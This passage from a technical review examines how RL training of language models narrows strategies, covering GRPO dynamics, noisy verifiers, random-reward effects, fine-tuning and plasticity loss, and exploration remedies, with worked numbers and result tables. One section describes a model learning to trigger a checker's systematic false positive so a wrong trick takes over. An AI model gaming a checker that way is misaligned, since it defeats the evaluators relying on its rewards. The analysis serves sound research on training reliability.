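Suppose the model uses algebra on 30% of attempts and geometry on 10%, always correctly, and is wrong on the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, so both methods beat the average by 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, the softmax update adds 0.18 to the preference for algebra and 0.06 to the preference for geometry, so the ratio of their probabilities rises from 3 to about 3.4. The natural gradient adds 0.6 to both, which makes both more likely but leaves the ratio at 3.

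Under the natural gradient, only sampling noise can change the ratio. With pure neutral drift, algebra would win in about 75% of runs, which is its initial share of the correct answers. Under the softmax gradient, algebra's lead also grows on average, so it should win in more than 75% of runs, and in almost all of them if there is little noise.

Both papers contain pieces of this reconciliation. Rad and colleagues derive the softmax form for plain GRPO and the natural-gradient form for a version that penalises large policy changes at each update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive a winner-take-all equation for STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own correct answers. Their equation has the same form as the softmax equation. In both, the change in the ratio depends on the gap between the two probabilities.

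Lochab and colleagues' experiment behaved like the softmax version. Under neutral drift alone, an output with 41% of the initial probability would have had about a 1% chance of winning all five runs. But they chose a softmax update, so this result doesn't show which equation a real language model follows. In a large network, strategies share parameters, so training on one can raise or lower the probability of another in ways that neither equation includes.

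Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also ran a simulation with 12 possible answers, eight of them correct. With batches of 16, one answer took over after a median of about 4,700 updates. With batches of 64, no answer had taken over by 5,000 updates. This fits neutral drift, since larger batches are less noisy. But the result is hard to interpret because the appendix describes two GRPO updates, one of which involves no sampling noise as written. The other is the ordinary softmax gradient, which isn't neutral.

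Noise can reduce variety even if it favours no strategy. Suppose two methods each have a probability of 50%, and a random update moves 10 percentage points from one to the other. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, each method still has a probability of 50%, but entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 whichever method gains. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They show that an ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, but noise in repeated real updates lowers expected entropy under certain conditions.

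They also trained a model with a reward of −1 for every answer, which should push down the most common answers hardest and spread the probability out. Their theory predicts that noise should still lower entropy on average through rare, sharp drops, which they observed. Estimating advantages by subtracting the expected reward reduces noise, and it slowed the loss of entropy in their experiments. Baselines give some protection in bandits in the same way.

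Both the drift and the growing lead should slow as a model improves, because more of its groups will contain only correct answers and so produce no update.

### Giving rare correct answers more weight

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty when the model's probability is spread unevenly over correct answers. In practice, it redistributes the advantage among the correct answers in a group while keeping the total the same. If there are n of them, answer i gets the share

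wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/qᵢ) / Σ(1/qⱼ)

where qᵢ is the answer's probability relative to the other correct answers and τ sets the strength of the correction. The experiments on language models used τ = 0.2. If three correct answers have probabilities in the ratio 2:1:1, the common one gets 0.92 times its usual advantage and the other two get 1.04 times theirs. With four correct answers, one far rarer than the rest could get up to 1.6 times its usual advantage.

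In the experiment with 20 outputs, UCPO kept the three correct outputs almost equally likely and left hardly any probability on wrong ones. Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
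| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO improved pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points but lowered pass@1 by two points for the smallest model. Its lead over other methods of preserving diversity was much smaller. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a method that gives extra advantage for entropy reached 83.1%. The largest gain, from 43.3% to 56.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, is four more problems out of 30, and the results table doesn't include the spread between seeds.

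Correct answers also became more varied. On average, 21.5% of the mathematical expressions in a UCPO answer appeared in none of the other correct answers to the same problem, compared with 18.2% for GRPO. This is better evidence of different methods than token entropy, but two write-ups of the same method can also contain different equations. UCPO has a similar weakness. It measures rarity by the probability of the text, so an unusual wording of the standard method can count as a rare answer. A wrong method that passed the checker can also count as rare, and UCPO would then give it more weight than GRPO does.

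Huang and colleagues propose conditional KL regularisation, which is meant to keep the original model's proportions among correct answers instead of making them equal. An ordinary KL penalty penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, which also makes it harder to stop giving wrong answers. The conditional version applies only to correct answers. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it preserved their variety and allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. After 20 passes through the training problems, models with no penalty were more accurate on similar problems but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 set.

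### When the checker makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues' main question was how many checking errors GRPO can tolerate. Their answer depends on

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes. If these are 90% and 20%, their difference, J, is 0.7, so a correct answer earns 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the same baseline from both, so correct answers have a higher average advantage whenever J is positive.

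The analysis predicts that if J is positive, the model will keep improving until it gives only correct answers. If J is negative, it will learn to give wrong answers, and if J is zero, it will not move in either direction on average. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that while J stays positive, noise in the checker changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

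They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates, with eight answers per problem. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt:

| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
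|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning very well. The experiment ended while the accuracies were still far apart, so it doesn't show whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

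The kind of error also mattered in the two settings with J = 0.3. The predicted speed is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At an accuracy of 12.8%, this is about 1.6 when the checker rejects 70% of correct answers and 0.7 when it passes 70% of wrong ones. Learning should therefore have started more than twice as fast in the first setting, but the gains were 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively.

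Small groups may explain part of the difference. In the first case, only 3.8% of answers pass. If every problem were equally hard, 73% of groups of eight would contain no passing answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. Rad and colleagues' equations describe the average update when the reward statistics are known accurately, so they don't account for these groups.

They also leave out what happens on problems that the model sees only a few times. Suppose the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and the checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. J is 0.95, which is excellent. In two groups of eight, however, the chance of getting any correct answer is about 15%, while the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is about 56%. The model is much more likely to have a wrong method reinforced than a correct one, and the reinforcement will usually be strong because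 few other answers pass. Later failures should correct the mistake if the model uses the same method on many other problems, but it may never get that evidence if the method is specific to this one.

According to Rad and colleagues, this sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so groups of 32 have half as much as groups of eight. But their threshold concerns the average movement, and individual runs can still move when J = 0, just as Mao and colleagues' model lost four points of accuracy when a coin toss decided every reward.

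The threshold also assumes that the checker's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls such errors random and contrasts them with systematic errors, which depend on other features of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

Suppose a checker passes every answer that uses a certain trick, and the model uses the trick in 1% of its wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 1%, so J looks excellent. But an answer with the trick gets the same reward as a correct one. Under the softmax equation, the trick will therefore tend to take over if it starts out more common than any correct method. If the trick and a correct method start out equally common, chance can decide which one takes over. As the trick spreads, the false-positive rate rises and J falls towards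 zero. If the trick took over by chance, this would be lock-in in the full sense, and more rewards from the same checker wouldn't correct it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that systematic errors could slow training, make it level off below the best result or make it collapse, depending on the error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied noisy checking of code, including errors that affected every answer in a group in the same way. But in its controlled tests, the noise changed each time a problem came up again, so the model couldn't learn to exploit a permanent error.

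### What happens in full-size models

There is good evidence that GRPO can narrow the range of problems a full-size model can solve. Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the MATH dataset. Training raised its pass@1, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original on two of the three test sets.

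When Yu and colleagues multiplied the advantages of correct answers by ten, entropy fell fastest and the model did worse when given many attempts. When they divided those advantages by ten, the model solved about as many problems in 256 attempts as the original model did, although training sometimes became unstable. These results support the idea that strongly reinforcing sampled successes narrows a model, but not that chance decides which strategy survives.

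Some results suggest that language models often don't settle on whichever correct strategy they happened to sample. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) found that GRPO's solutions clustered around a standard, simple algebraic one, as we would expect if training tends to favor methods that were already common. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which a model learned several methods during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then made it settle on the most accurate one. In the paper's own experiments, the model learned to use different methods for different types of problem. A model that does either is choosing strategies by their results, so this kind of narrowing would be ordinary successful learning.

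The small simulations also differ from real training in how often they repeat a problem. Lochab and colleagues updated their simulated policy 300 times on a single problem. They trained their language models on each problem only twice, with eight answers each time, so the models learned from 16 answers per problem. Most of the narrowing on any one problem must therefore have come from training on others. The same mechanism could still work through general habits, such as trying algebra first, but these experiments didn't measure such habits during training.

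A fall in entropy is also weak evidence. Huang and colleagues point out that wrong answers are usually much more varied than correct ones, so greater accuracy alone lowers a model's entropy. Suppose the entropy is 20 among correct answers and 80 among wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the weighted average falls from 56 to 38, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

Chance affects what full-size models learn. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models for accuracy with three random seeds and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the direction of the effect changed. They varied more between seeds than between training for accuracy and training for faithful reasoning. But three runs can't show whether early samples caused this variation, and the measurement doesn't identify a problem-solving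 strategy.

To test this directly, researchers would need many seeds and a label for the method behind each correct answer. None of these studies reports such a test on a full-size model.

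## How much of a language model's strategy is settled before reinforcement learning begins?

A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights, so it has to learn its strategy in training. A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits it learned from predicting large amounts of text (pretraining) and often from copying example answers (supervised fine-tuning). If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens those habits, early luck may matter little, because runs that differ only in their random seed start with the same habits and would tend to end up with the same strategy.

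### Rewards from a coin toss

Training a language model on rewards that contain no information can show how much it had already learned before reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

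A reward decided by coin toss accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero, and Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts no change in accuracy on average. Llama and OLMo models came closer to that prediction, since random rewards gave them little or no gain and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and about 28% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for less than half of the gain. So the model must also have improved in other ways, or code must have helped most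 on the problems where the model hadn't been using it.

A simpler intervention supports the link with code. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

But reinforcement learning can weaken an inherited habit. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, used code in 92.2% of its answers, although it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less, and switching away from code accounted for nearly all of its improvement under the rewards that changed its approach. Answers without code were still common enough for GRPO to sample. If 7.8% of answers to every problem avoided code, about 48% of groups of eight would contain at least one.

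### Three explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. With a typical limit of 20%, a reward stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the answer, and a penalty stops lowering it once it is more than 20% below.

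With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average inside these limits but not outside them. A token that started at 50% gets an average push down if it rises above 60% and an average push up if it falls below 40%. A token that started at 85% gets an average push up if it falls below 68%, but it never gets the matching push down because its probability would have to exceed 102%. Clipping can therefore make common tokens more common, whether or not they lead to correct answers.

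When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised accuracy, which could rise or fall by chance and differed greatly between seeds. With clipping, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points at each of the four reward probabilities they tested, from 0.1% to 70%. If rises and falls had been equally likely, four rises would have happened only one time in sixteen. This suggests that clipping favoured the model's existing habits, and that chance had more influence on the direction of learning without it.

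Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem this way. If so, random rewards might have helped the model recall memorised answers without teaching it any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation shortcuts.

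To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. This is good evidence that the gains depend on the test, but the new problems differed in other ways besides being unseen. They were pure calculation, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers because exact ones were too rare.

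Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues think clipping strengthened the memorised answers, which already had high probabilities. Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with memorisation playing a role. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

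Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculated an upper limit on the average push from clipping and concluded that the push is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models. Qwen's memorised answers can't explain those gains. They argue that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy doesn't improve accuracy by itself. *Checking the Checkers* describes their alternative explanation as model strength, meaning that an already capable model can benefit from random rewards, and treats the question as open.

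Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may not be useful learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on questions in the standard chat format, which it hadn't seen in pretraining, and that much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to that format. Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

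This problem could affect many other results, because 44 of the 46 training studies covered by *Checking the Checkers* used a Qwen model. An improvement in one of these models could easily come from behavior the model learned before reinforcement learning rather than from the reward.

### Staying close to the starting point

Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" to mean a bias that comes from pretraining, so lucky early rewards can't cause it. To control what a network learned first, they pretrained a small one to recognise images such as handwritten digits, with some classes much rarer than others. The frequency of the i-th most common class was proportional to 1/i^β. With ten classes and β = 1.2, the most common would make up about 41% of the images and the rarest about 2.6%. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the right class.

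The pretrained network's pass@k fell when it trained on mostly common classes or on all classes equally. Training on mostly rare classes raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later fell because the network forgot the common classes. A network that started with random weights did not show such a decline on any of the three datasets. The pretrained network took longer to learn the rare classes when its pretraining was more uneven.

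The researchers couldn't control the pretraining of full-size models, so they measured how far reinforcement learning had moved several published ones. For each, they calculated a linear approximation, which predicts the trained model's outputs from its change in weights and the slope of the outputs at the starting point. This is like predicting the height of a curve from its tangent. The prediction is accurate if the model's internal features have hardly changed, as in the lazy learning that Lyle and colleagues studied.

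The gap between predicted and actual probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and about 0.05 between a 65–35 split and an even one. Features also changed much less in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

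These models clearly stayed close to their starting points, but that doesn't mean they couldn't have moved further. A linear approximation is accurate for any small enough change in the weights, and this one began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues trained for longer. Even a small change in weights can turn a method the model uses half the time into one it uses almost always, and chance could decide which of two familiar methods the model comes to favour.

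### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to settle a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RLVR could reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, which suggests that it mainly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. ProRL, a study of much longer training also from 2025, found that models could learn to solve more problems on some unfamiliar reasoning tasks. In 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that a model learned new strategies on extremely hard tasks after making little progress for a long time.

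To see how difficulty affects learning, Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of 7,500 mathematics problems. They discarded problems that the trained model never solved and sorted the rest by its accuracy. They then trained new copies for 512 steps on different parts of the data and measured pass@128 on three test sets:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
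|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.77% | 53.91% | 94.31% |
| Full set | 67.87% | 48.83% | 93.24% |
| Hard only | 69.87% | 52.98% | 94.51% |
| Easy only | 66.38% | 49.18% | 92.47% |

Training on easy problems narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, while training on hard ones kept it about the same. The gain on MATH-500 was one problem out of 500, and the researchers ran each setting only once. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems did less harm than training on the full set, but pass@128 on OlympiadBench still fell from 61.0% to 57.8%.

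As training on hard problems continued up to 2,048 steps, the Qwen model's overall pass@128 fell, but it solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had never solved. Some of these gains may not reflect new abilities. A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so it could look unable to solve the problem and then succeed later without having learned anything. Chance alone can't easily explain a steady rise during training, though.

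Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose that both sides of the dispute may be right. On familiar mathematics, a model can learn to solve some hard problems while forgetting how to solve easier ones, so pass@k over the whole test doesn't reflect the gain. On unfamiliar tasks, it has less to forget, so new abilities raise the score. This is plausible, but their large-model experiments covered only mathematics, so they didn't test the explanation for unfamiliar tasks.

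A starting model's habits may strongly affect what reinforcement learning can change in a short run, but less so in a long one. A longer run doesn't guarantee a better strategy, since the model may lose useful habits along with bad ones.

### Too much fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model better at a task while leaving it less able to improve. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for five different lengths of time and then gave every version the same 400 steps of GRPO. These are the averages over three seeds:

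| Passes through the fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

With every seed, the version that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it. Changing the seed mattered much less, typically moving the best score three to eight points up or down. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's starting point can affect its score more than luck during training does, but the researchers didn't record which programming strategies the models used.

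The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The gap was much smaller in a separate evaluation with more attempts per problem, where pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 59.7% for the shortest fine-tuning and 55.3% for the longest.

Aphale and Liu think the model's answers had become too similar. With eight answers per group, more than half the groups have identical rewards once a model's success rate falls below 8.3%. In one seed, the success rate of the version with the longest fine-tuning fell from 8.5% after 50 steps to 2% after 200, so it could learn nothing from most groups. This explains why the model then stayed stuck, but not why its success rate had dropped so far from its starting level. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started with success rates of 35 to 41%, and all its versions did about equally well.

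In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) blame a loss of plasticity instead. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model after two and after 32 passes through its fine-tuning data. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was similar, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but its entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024. During reinforcement learning, the model trained for 32 passes had larger gradients, yet its weights changed less and its scores improved less.

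With entropy that low, the model may be able to learn but lack varied answers to learn from. Researchers could check this by training both versions on the same varied set of answers, including some that the versions produced themselves, as in the test described earlier for stuck game-playing agents.

### Size and order in pretraining

Pretraining alone can also make a model slower to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and measured how quickly it learned.

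At first, earlier languages helped most models learn Vietnamese faster. After enough cycles, every model became slower again. Larger models took longer to reach that point, which the researchers estimated as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent individual tokens. A model ten times as large can therefore train on about 6.7 times as much text before it starts to slow down. Extending the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion.

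Those estimates go far beyond the models tested, and the measured changes in learning speed were often small. But learning also slowed in the three smallest models when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so sudden changes of task weren't the only cause. Larger weights, inactive units and unusual attention patterns became more common during training, but none consistently predicted when a model's learning would slow.

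The order of pretraining data may matter too. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) split pretraining into two halves for models of three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Some models were trained on English throughout, while others were trained first on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then on the same mostly English data for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that started with something other than English were worse at predicting English.

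These models had also seen about half as much English, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order. Harwani and Zheng say each half was long enough for learning to level off, which makes the difference in quantity less important but doesn't remove it.

Their image experiments were better controlled. Small networks that first learned random labels did worse on a later task than networks of the same size trained on that task from the start, even after long training. The gap almost disappeared in large networks. The researchers suggest that large networks can learn the new task with units that the old one hardly used. The gap persisted in larger language models, perhaps because they were also trained on more data.

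None of these pretraining experiments included rewards. They show that a model's history can affect how easily it learns something new, but not whether that history determines which problem-solving strategy it uses after reinforcement learning.

### Separating habit from luck

An experiment could vary inherited habits and early luck independently. Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one model to use algebra for 30%, 50% or 70% of their answers and geometry for the rest, with equal accuracy. They would keep the fine-tuning short so that it didn't make some copies harder to train. They would train each copy with reinforcement learning using 20 random seeds and label the method behind every answer.

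If training only drifts at random between equally good methods, algebra should take over in about 14 of the 20 runs that start with 70% algebra. If training strengthens the more common method, algebra should take over in nearly all of them. Drift alone would produce 20 wins out of 20 in less than one in a thousand such experiments. When runs start with an even split, luck should lead to different winners in different runs. If the same method won consistently, that would suggest some other inherited bias, such as features that make algebra easier to learn.

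Changing the seed changes everything random about a run, so the researchers would also need to control the early samples. For the first 20 steps of each run, they could toss a coin to decide whether to leave out some of the successful algebra answers or some of the successful geometry ones. After that, all runs would train normally. If the method favoured in those 20 steps became dominant more often, early luck would have caused at least part of the outcome.

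*Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control, so another group of runs could use them throughout. If the use of algebra still rose from 70% in nearly every run, the training method would be strengthening the habit without any evidence that algebra works.

A test for lock-in needs one method to be worse than the other. The researchers could repeat the experiment with problems on which algebra succeeds 70% of the time and geometry 80%, and count the runs that still end with algebra. If inherited habit is responsible, most of those runs should come from the copies that started with more algebra, whichever answers the researchers left out. If early luck is responsible, most should come from runs whose first 20 steps favoured algebra, including runs that started with an even split.

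## Which remedies prevent premature commitment, and what do they cost?

The right remedy depends on why an agent is stuck. More exploration doesn't help a network that can no longer learn from good data. A reset can repair such a network, but it can't provide data the agent never collected. Remedies also have drawbacks, usually lost reward while the agent tests worse options, or extra computation.

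### Returning to the option that looked worse

In the earlier example of two slot machines that pay one coin with probabilities of 0.5 (A) and 0.6 (B), a greedy agent trapped on A can escape by choosing at random on one pull in ten. But if it never stops doing this, it keeps losing 0.005 coins per pull on average, even after it learns that B is better. Making random choices rarer over time reduces this loss. As with policy gradients, the agent is certain to keep returning to B if the probability of a random choice on pull t shrinks like 1/t, but not if it shrinks like 1/t².

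An optimistic agent treats an option it has hardly tried as if it might be very good. It pulls the machine with the highest upper confidence bound, which in a common version is

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the machine's average payout so far, n is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls so far. After one win from A and one loss from B, A scores 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 and B scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the agent pulls A. Each further pull of A shrinks A's bonus and slightly raises B's. Even if A paid every time, B would have the higher score after A's fifth pull (1.89 versus 1.85), and the agent would try B again. Trying B again can correct an underestimate of its payout, which pure exploitation would leave uncorrected.

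The agent never stops testing A, but it tests it less and less often. It takes A roughly 880 times in the first 10,000 pulls, which costs about 88 coins, and roughly 2,500 times in a million pulls, which costs about 250. Choosing at random on one pull in ten costs at least 50 coins over 10,000 pulls and 5,000 over a million. Optimism therefore costs far fewer coins in a long run, but not necessarily in a short one. It also costs many coins when there are thousands of options, because the agent has to try each of them before it can settle.

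In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, an agent chooses each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best. The agent draws one plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs and pulls the machine with the higher draw. If it starts by treating every payout rate as equally likely, then after one win from A and one loss from B, B gets the higher draw one time in six. If many more pulls show that A pays about half the time, and B still has only its one loss, B gets the higher draw one time in four. Even if B had lost four times in a row instead of once, the agent would still choose it about 3% of the time.

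The method depends on the agent judging its own uncertainty correctly. An agent that mistakenly counted each result ten times would treat B's single loss as ten losses and choose B only about once in 2,000 pulls. Exact beliefs are easy to calculate for two slot machines but not for a large neural network.

### Exploring many steps ahead

An agent often has to take several unusual actions in a row to find a better reward. Suppose 21 rooms lie in a line, with a small reward in the leftmost room and a treasure in the rightmost. The agent starts in the leftmost room and has 20 moves per attempt, so it reaches the treasure only by going right every time. If it moves at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it has already learned to stay near the small reward and picks a random direction on one move in ten, it goes right on only 5% of moves and succeeds about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

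The agent needs a reason to keep moving to the right when the rooms along the way give no reward. A curiosity bonus can provide one, and so can an ensemble of value estimates. Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains several value estimates on different random selections of the agent's experience. At the start of each attempt, the agent picks one estimate at random and follows it to the end. If one estimate in ten happens to overvalue the right end, about one attempt in ten goes all the way there. If the agent picked a new estimate at every move, it would usually be following one of the other nine and would keep turning back.

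Ten separate networks need about ten times the computation. Sharing most of their layers takes less, but then their estimates tend to agree even about rooms the agent has never visited, which leaves the agent no incentive to explore them. Dai and colleagues' disagreement bonus had a similar problem, as it made almost no difference with two value estimates but helped with sixteen.

### How a language model stops exploring

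A language model samples its tokens at random, so it explores without any extra rule until its probabilities become too uneven. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this happens early. In training runs on eleven models, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains. This rapid fall is called entropy collapse. The researchers fitted the formula

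R = b − a × e^H

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, accuracy is about 33% at an entropy of 1 and can't rise above 50%, the value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it runs out. But the formula describes runs without any entropy control, and in those runs lower entropy went with higher accuracy. It can't tell us what would happen if someone kept entropy high.

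Their explanation of why entropy falls also helps show how surprise affects commitment. Suppose a model uses one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the common method succeeds and rises to 95%, entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the rare method succeeds and rises to 20%, entropy rises to 0.72 bits. A surprising success therefore makes the model less committed, at least until the rare method becomes the more likely one. Entropy falls mostly when likely methods succeed or unlikely ones fail.

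Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that target the small share of tokens whose updates most narrow the model's range of outputs. Clip-Cov leaves some of those tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' own guide to running these methods, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.6%, Clip-Cov 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%.

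### Entropy bonuses and wider clipping

An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the model's entropy to what training maximises. The multiple is hard to choose, since *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found the results highly sensitive to both it and the training data. Cui and colleagues found a plain bonus ineffective. An adaptive bonus switches on only when entropy falls below a chosen level, and grows stronger for as long as entropy stays below that level.

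Another remedy is to adjust clipping, which limits how far a batch can move a token's probability. Under GRPO's usual upper limit of 20%, a token at 90% can rise freely, while one at 1% can reach only 1.2% in one batch and would need at least 22 batches to reach 50%. *DAPO* (2025) raised the upper limit to 28%, which would cut that minimum to 16. It kept the lower limit because loosening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

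When *DAPO* added the wider limit to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 36% to 38%. This is a small gain on a test of 30 problems, and other changes produced most of the method's total improvement.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared these remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

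| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Wider upper clipping | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |

Compared with GRPO at four updates per batch, the remedies raised pass@64 by 2.5 to 4.6 points and hardly changed accuracy. Making only one update per batch did about as well as most of them, but the model then earned less reward on its training problems. Outside mathematics, wider clipping lowered average pass@64 on two tests of coding and instruction-following to 49.3%, compared with 52.5% for GRPO and 55.3% for the untrained model.

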